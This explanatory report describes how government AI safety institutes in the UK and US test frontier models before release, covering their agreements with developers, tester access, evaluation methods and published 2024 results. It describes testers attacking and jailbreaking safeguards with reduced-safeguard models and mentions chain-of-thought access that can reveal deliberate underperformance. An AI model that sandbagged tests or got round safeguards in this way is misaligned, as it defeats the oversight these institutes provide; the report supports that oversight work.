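# Government AI safety institute tests before release as checks on developers' capability claims

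## What is being checked, and who checks it?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger national security or public safety. The United Kingdom launched its institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same week. Both institutes now test many of the leading companies' models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Before a company releases a powerful model, it usually reaches a view on what the model cannot do, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network unaided. A developer's conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or has too little of it to matter, is an inability claim. A pre-deployment test, which evaluates the model or a near-final version of it before release, is one of the few ways for anyone outside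 the company to check such a claim.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made an inability claim of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together. The two models shared a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its own conclusions about risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 could not significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The company's own safety policy therefore required no extra safeguards for Sonnet 4, and Anthropic released it with the ordinary ones. Anthropic could not reach the same conclusion about Opus 4, so it released that model with extra filters that screen for weapons-related conversations and with tighter security against theft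 of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Thresholds and the three forms of conclusion

The two releases were separated by a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in every policy it studied, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models crossed thresholds for weapons development, which triggered stronger protections under their developers' policies.

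A policy states its threshold in words, such as "significant help", but a test produces a score, so somebody has to decide which scores meet the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute would like this to work. Testers would first map a route from an ability to a real harm, for instance from skill at writing certain code to an attack on critical infrastructure. They would then attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results count as above it. The institute called this a longer-term ambition. Until someone achieves it, drawing a conclusion from a score takes a good deal of judgement, and the developer is the first to make that judgement.

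Developers commonly reach one of three conclusions, each of which needs a different check: the model lacks the ability, the developer cannot rule it out, or the model has it but safeguards contain it.

The claim about Sonnet 4 is simply that the model lacks the capability. An outside tester can disprove such a claim by getting the model to do the task it is said to be unable to do. A failed attempt supports the claim, but much less strongly than a success would count against it, because the tester may have had too little time or skill.

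Anthropic added the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was past the threshold, but it was no longer confident, as it had been with earlier models, that the model was below it. Outside evidence could move such a conclusion either way. The developer would welcome evidence that the model was less capable, since this might justify lifting protections that cost money and sometimes block legitimate users.

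When a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends mainly on the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from accessing that ability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may still release a model that reaches its "High" capability level if it judges that these safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. More tests of the model's ability would add little at that point, so a tester who wants to check OpenAI's judgement has to try to get past the safeguards.

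A developer can reach more than one of these conclusions about the same release. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold just described, but it did rule out the next one up, which would have required even stronger protections. So when a model becomes strong enough to need stricter safeguards, its developer can still make an inability claim, but about a higher threshold, where the harm at stake is larger.

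### Why an outside check matters

In all of these cases the developer holds nearly every role. It writes the threshold, chooses or builds the tests, runs and marks them, and interprets doubtful scores. It also earns money from the release and bears the cost of any extra protections or delay. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper presented to Parliament, gave this as one of the main reasons for a public testing body. It said that the companies that built the most advanced systems were doing most of the evaluations of them, to no common standard of quality, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Ministers wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

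The UK AI Security Institute later argued that an outside tester's independence extends to choosing which risks to test for. A company can report all its results honestly and still leave out a test whose results would have worried people.

Governments also have secret knowledge that even an independent private auditor would lack. Judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work can require such knowledge about weapons and the people who seek them. The UK government argued that, for this reason, only states can run some national security tests.

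This doesn't mean developers' conclusions are usually wrong. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it had doubts about the model, and a company knows its own model better than an outside team with a few weeks of access. Testing methods are also unsettled for both developers and outside testers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, offers only a snapshot of practices in a quickly changing science. The narrower case for an outside check is that readers of a system card have no good way to tell whether a negative finding reflects careful testing or just suits the developer.

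### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments took up this argument at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing. The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for determining the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies". *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023), a news report in the Oman Observer, stated more specifically that leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test new frontier models before releasing them.

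Governments agreed that they had a role in seeing that external testing occurs, but not on what should happen if a test went badly. The statement was not legally binding.

Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. They promised to publish policies setting out thresholds for severe risk and what they would do as a model approached them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published such a policy. According to the AI Security Institute, 27 countries and the European Union also recognised at Seoul that states had a role in defining thresholds. The commitments gave testers a written standard, and a test result means more when the developer has already said publicly which abilities would oblige it to act.

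### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). The institute launched on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as putting the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months assembling a team to evaluate frontier models, on a permanent footing.

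The UK AI Safety Institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its founding paper gave it three jobs, which were to test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The testing covered help with weapons and cybercrime, the strength of safeguards, the danger of losing control of a system, bias, discrimination, and effects on democracy.

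On 14 February 2025 the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The change made less difference to inability claims than the new name suggests. *Early lessons*, which the institute wrote before the renaming, shows that its misuse work already prioritised chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, the fields that most of developers' thresholds cover.

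An early progress report by the AI Safety Institute put its research team at two dozen. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than 100 technical staff. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions the government divided among other departments in July 2026. The government moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

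### The US centre

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, described the American, British and Singaporean bodies as responses to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. Governments know too little about a new technology's harms while it is still easy to steer, and by the time they know enough, it has become hard to change. Testing models early is an attempt to learn about the harms sooner.

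The Trump administration kept the testing but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact within the government. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

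The centre changed its name again after an executive order from President Trump in autumn 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Agencies hurried to comply. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reported on the effort at NASA, and *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) described a State Department cable that extended the change to websites and official titles. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the centre's new official name, as did AISI in a post of 12 October 2026. The centre's published assessments, including one of a Chinese model released in June 2026, still carry the older acronym, CAISI.

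Testing is only part of the centre's remit. NIST asks it to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which matches the thresholds in developers' policies fairly well. On the same page, NIST also asks it to assess foreign rivals' systems, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure US dominance of international standards. A body with those duties is independent of any one developer, but it is less clearly neutral about how American developers fare.

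The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It had no permanent head when the story ran. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the reporter that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported more specifically that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber chiefs.

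Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right. The arrangement leaves the centre's independence from politics in more doubt than its independence from the companies.

### Neither is a licensing authority

Neither government set up its institute to keep AI models off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence, as a medicines regulator can with drugs. The UK's founding paper said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Three years later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still said that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements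 for developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute could not compel a company to hand over a model; it relies on the companies' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. In the United States, NIST's description of the centre refers to voluntary agreements and voluntary standards.

The science is an obstacle as well as the law. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute judged it "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a given system is safe. Even if Parliament gave the institute a veto, its staff would still lack tests good enough to support a certificate. They could more easily justify refusing one, because a dangerous ability that testers have seen in a model is much easier to establish than the absence of one.

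The US government has legal powers that can apply to an AI model, including export controls, but they belong to other officials, not the testing centre.

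## What have developers agreed to, and what access do testers get?

What the two institutes can test before release depends on their agreements with developers. The UK government has published several of its agreements in full, but NIST has announced the American agreements without releasing the texts.

| Agreement | Text | Legal force | Length and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024, since renegotiated | Withheld | Non-binding, according to the trade press | Not public |
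| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Announcement only | Not stated | Not public |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Public | Voluntary, not legally binding | No fixed term, no exit clause |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Public | Voluntary, not legally binding | No fixed term, no exit clause |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Public | Voluntary, not legally binding | 36 months, no exit clause |
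| UK with Microsoft, May 2026 | Announcement only | Not stated | Not public |

### The US agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and are not usually legally enforceable. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure capabilities and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

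The rest of the terms are secret. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that a NIST spokesperson refused to share the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities". *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements. NIST said the new versions reflected the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say which terms had changed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* added only that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

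On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and what NIST calls targeted research. They also permit testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group of national security experts from several agencies. NIST says the agreements are meant to support safety and to help the government clearly understand "the state of international AI competition". It also says they were written to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, which may mean that they contain few fixed terms.

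Microsoft's description of its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reads more like a research partnership than an inspection. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions tests of the company's frontier models, but most of what it says about CAISI concerns methods. Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it.

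### The UK memoranda

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) was testing unreleased models well before the government published any agreement about such testing. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with its US counterpart, as Alder reported for the news site FedScoop.

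The memoranda that followed are broad partnership documents that the companies signed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time. They mainly cover topics such as public services, scientific research and data centres, and each has about a paragraph on AISI. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties say they will continue a research collaboration with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is worded more loosely, stating that the work "may include" an expanded partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information.

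Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company provides AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchanges information on signs of accelerating AI progress. The memorandum does not define priority access, which could mean access before the public, access before other outside testers, or just prompt access. None of the three memoranda mentions testing before release.

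All three memoranda state that they do not affect any binding agreements, so stronger terms on access or confidentiality may exist in separate contracts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, which suggests that AISI has its own agreement. Google DeepMind also has a second memorandum, for research. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it provides for shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning, and builds on two years of collaboration that included model testing.

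The most recent partnership, with Microsoft, is the least documented. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, a notice of a few sentences, lists the research topics and refers readers to Microsoft's announcement for the rest.

### What testers get in practice

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of access that goes far beyond anything in the public texts. Both were presenting collaborations they were proud of, so these are probably examples of access at its best. AISI supported the main point, writing in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, including tools and safeguard details that are not public.

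The most useful thing a developer can supply for checking an inability claim is a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns little about whether it could have helped. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on a less guarded version and refine it against more guarded ones, and could measure capability on the versions that did not refuse.

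It is less clear whether developers must provide such copies. NIST says they "frequently" do, which implies that sometimes they don't. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reported that the May 2026 deals call for models with reduced or disabled safeguards. That would be one of the most important terms in the agreements, but NIST's announcement describes it only as a common practice.

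Testers who check safeguards as well as capability need to know how the safeguards work. AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on what counts as misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts, which would have kept interrupting the testers, and selectively disabled other protections so the testers could probe one component at a time.

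Developers' staff take an active part in the testing. OpenAI's teams met AISI about once a week and built special configurations in response to its results. Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. It gave them details of its safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the scores that its classifiers (filters that spot attempts to misuse a model) assign to a conversation. This help saves testers a great deal of time, but they also rely on the company to explain the system and set it up properly, so they are less independent than they would be with a model they could run and modify themselves.

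Much less is publicly known about how long testers get with a new model. No published agreement sets a minimum. AISI's months of work with OpenAI are a poor guide to how long testers get before a release, because OpenAI deliberately avoided tying that work to a single launch. The closest thing to a public US figure is in the executive order of June 2026, in which the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models with strong cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could comply by giving much less.

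Some testing takes place after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and used the time to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the version that the public was already using. Government testers also examined Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, and it covers the product people use rather than a near-final copy, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

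### What testers usually lack

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of what it gave testers includes the model's weights or an account of how the company trained it. Some testers may still have received them, but both companies were describing their most generous access and would have had reason to mention them. Testers without the weights cannot retrain a model themselves to see whether a hidden ability emerges, and they can examine its internal workings only through tools the developer provides. They may also be unable to tell whether a model had already seen the answers to their questions if they lack details of its training.

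Testers may also see only part of the developer's own evidence. OpenAI, describing its work with outside testers in general, said it shares early versions of a model and "select evaluation results". It gave several organisations, but not every tester, direct access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, which can reveal deliberate underperformance.

Developers have understandable reasons to limit access. Weights are a company's most valuable secret, and each additional copy must be protected. CAISI is working on ways around this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes their formal research agreement on evaluation methods that preserve privacy. If the research succeeds, testers might learn more about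 a model without holding a copy of it.

### How many models, and which are missing

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations cannot be compared with AISI's total of more than 30 models by late 2025, since a single model can go through several evaluations. Neither figure shows how much testing happened before release. CAISI's total appears to include assessments of models already on the market. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models and described only one of them, Opus 4.5, as a pre-release version. Neither total can be used to judge coverage without knowing what share of major releases each institute tested in advance.

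Some developers are outside the arrangements. NIST's two announcements name five companies, and Meta is not among them. Meta did sign a White House accord on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, separate from the testing agreements.

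Chinese developers have no announced agreement with either institute, but the institutes have still tested their models. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, and AISI has tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can run the model privately and retrain it without anyone's permission. In that respect, the institutes have fuller access to these models than to their American partners' models. But they get that access on the same day as everyone else, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

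A company with an agreement can also withhold a model from testing. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing after a request from the White House, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, calls Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. Days before that statement, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its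 hundreds of millions of free users.

Fortune (2025) asked Google in April whether the British or the American institute had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. It published a brief model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced this with a longer card, which included the inability claim that the model was not yet dangerous, despite "significant" progress in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in the longer card but did not name them.

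On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the Seoul summit. Signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name every agency and outside tester involved and say exactly when each had done its testing.

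Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said AISI and other outside testers had put Gemini 2.5, like its other models, through "rigorous safety checks". It also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

Google's two statements are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. AISI's tests could not have informed the decision to open the model to the public. It is also unclear whether AISI had reported anything by 28 April, when Google published its conclusion about hacking.

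The parliamentarians had a stronger case than Google on disclosure, since Google took five months to answer a question it had promised to answer. Their case on the timing of the test is weaker. As TIME and Nolan describe it, the Seoul pledge required companies to say whether governments had been involved, but did not require companies to involve them before release. The understanding at Bletchley came closer to requiring that, but it was not binding either.

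Much of the dispute was over whether an experimental release counts as deployment, and Google held that it does not. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The American memoranda of 2024 may allow developers to argue the same way, because NIST has never said publicly what makes a new model "major" or who decides.

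### Does a developer have to wait for the results?

No published term requires a developer to delay a release until an institute has finished testing. The published terms also do not require the developer to accept the findings, explain why it rejects them, or revise its own conclusion about what the model cannot do. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is the strongest public wording, but it does not guarantee AISI any time to test the model before launch. NIST says that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides how to respond to a bad result.

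The unpublished American agreements could include further terms, quite plausibly a request for a certain number of days before launch and a promise to respond to findings in writing. A binding duty to wait seems unlikely, because OpenAI and Anthropic both call their work with the institutes voluntary. In Britain, Anthropic's decision over Mythos 5.1 suggests that AISI had no enforceable right to the model.

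Developers have continued to cooperate largely because they benefit from it. Microsoft cites the institutes' national security expertise, and both OpenAI and Anthropic credit government testers with finding weaknesses that their own staff had missed. These benefits give developers a stronger reason to let a government attack their safeguards, since the flaws it finds can usually be repaired, than to delay a launch while it finishes checking a claim that a model lacks some capability. An unwelcome result from that check might mean expensive new protections or a later release.

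## How does a government test measure a dangerous capability?

Because testers can't watch someone make a biological weapon with a model's help, they measure performance on harmless tasks that require the same skills. They then have to show that the results reflect the real danger. The AI Security Institute's methods range from question sets that software can run and mark within days to laboratory trials that last for months. Quicker methods generally reveal less about real harm.

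### Question sets

The cheapest method is an exam. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions, and another model marks the answers using a rubric that specialists wrote. Testers check its marks against those of human experts.

A model's raw score means little without knowing how people do on the same exam, so testers also give the exam to human specialists and use their score as the expert baseline. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model could therefore outscore the biology experts with less than half the marks.

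The baseline also depends on the conditions the experts work under. In AISI's early 2024 tests, the experts had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix. With less time or no internet, they would probably have scored lower, which would have made the same models look more dangerous.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the others. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, argue that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of what a model can do.

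AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as writing a full set of instructions for a laboratory procedure, and scores the answers out of ten for feasibility. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To check the scores, AISI had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory. This ties the scores to physical results more firmly than an ordinary exam does, but it does not show whether a beginner could follow the instructions. AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

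### Agent tasks and cyber ranges

In an agent task, the model has to get something done on a computer. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with its next action. The software carries it out in a sealed-off virtual environment, then sends the model the result and a record of everything so far. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

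UK AISI wrote software called Inspect to run tests like these. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, issued shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, announced that anyone could use and modify it. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, including prompts, tools, long conversations and grading by another model. The US institute adopted it for some of its hacking and programming tests.

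Most of the hacking tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Marking needs no judgement because the model either produces the string or doesn't. AISI rates each challenge by the experience a person would need to solve it. The four levels are technical non-expert (such as a software engineer with no security training), apprentice (one to three years in the field), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten years).

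Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers count. An attacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. Testers therefore often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate per attempt is usually lower and better reflects how reliable the model is.

A single challenge tests one skill or a few, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps in the right order. To test whether a model can carry out such a sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long attack with little or no human help. One range has nine flags, each of which requires a sequence of actions, so testers can see how far a model gets even if it never finishes. In results AISI published in December 2025, models rarely captured the second or third flag. UK AISI reports that by spring 2026,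 two models had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

A model that completes a range has shown that it can link the steps of an attack in a controlled setting. AISI cautions that this performance may not carry over to the real world, where speed, cost and awkward systems all matter.

### Expert red-teaming

Automated tests usually leave the model to work alone, while a real attacker would step in when it got stuck. In red-teaming, specialists work with the model directly and try to get something harmful out of it. AISI sometimes gives them defined steps, such as the stages of a particular crime, and sometimes only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model can get toward it.

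With hacking tasks, the specialists may add hints or correct the model's work until it succeeds. This shows how much help a person would have to supply, which can matter more than whether the model succeeds alone. But the method is expensive. AISI says red-teaming usually covers fewer areas than automated testing and tries each scenario only once, so a good or bad result may partly reflect luck or the specialist's skill.

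Red-teamers also test a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to answer requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak shows that users can get past the refusals, but not that the answers are correct or that a criminal could use them.

### Trials with novices

Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns how much a model helps a person with only basic training, and none of these methods measures that directly. To measure it, researchers run an uplift study. They randomly divide people into two groups, give one group a model and the other only the internet, and compare how well each group does.

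Results from laboratory trials can differ sharply from exam scores. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). To test whether such skill would help beginners in the laboratory, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of those with a model completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

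This is good evidence that exam scores can overstate practical help, but weaker evidence that models give no help. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to reveal a modest effect. The researchers also saw signs that participants with a model got further through the intermediate steps.

The result was different for tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. How much a model would help a would-be attacker therefore depends a lot on whether they lack knowledge or practical skill, and a computer-based study can only address knowledge.

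Hacking needs no laboratory, so an uplift study can come closer to the real activity. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND to measure how much models help attackers who are not experts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

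Developers rarely hand over a model early enough before release for trials this long, so AISI has piloted testing in tiers instead. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they reveal a worrying jump in ability, AISI spends another week or two testing by hand, with tailored prompts and some red-teaming. In the most serious cases, it spends several weeks on full red-teaming and perhaps runs an uplift study. To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to the model. The first tier is the weak point, because an ability that the automated tests miss may not be investigated further.

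### Two published tests from 2024

On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. Newer models have long since surpassed both models, but the reports are worth reading as history because they describe a complete government test, and such full public accounts later became rare.

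The institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, ran separate tests and discussed the results. Both reports describe a similar procedure. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks, checked its work for faults in the set-up that might be limiting its performance, fixed what they could, and then ran the full tests. They gave the developers their initial findings before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both institutes tested Claude before release.

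Each report compares the new model with reference models that were already public, which gives a rough idea of how much new ability a release would make publicly available. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its June 2024 predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the list.

The table gives the main scores for hacking and for software and AI development. "Best other" is the highest score among the reference models in that test.

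| Test | How scored | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | Solved in at least 1 of 10 attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | Solved in at least 1 of 10 attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | Solved in at least 1 of 10 attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
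| Improving AI models (US) | Average, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | Average success rate | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | Average success rate | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | Average success rate | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

**Hacking.** The US institute used Cybench, a public set of challenges from professional competitions, and allowed models 100 messages per attempt. For comparison with humans, the set includes the time the first team took to solve each challenge in competition. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges, out of 40, that took the first team more than 75 minutes.

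The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Most were at the two lowest levels of difficulty, and only a few required the skill of a practitioner or an expert, so the tests gave little evidence of how a model would perform on the hardest challenges.

Specialists then gave Claude extra help with some of the challenges it had failed. In one, it found every device on the network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after a tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. These failures are more informative than a score of zero because they show that a person would have had to do much of the work.

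The most notable result for o1 was on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the model's work and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

**Biology.** Only the US institute published results. It used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. On parts where the human experts had been able to use tools, it gave the models software for working with DNA sequences. Claude scored well below the experts on planning gene cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It roughly matched them on tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, though it did much worse on sequences without the software.

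o1 appeared weaker than the experts in everything except tables. But when testers asked it each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, it matched them there as well. The US institute also turned some of the sequence questions into open-ended ones, and most of the models' scores fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had been flattering them.

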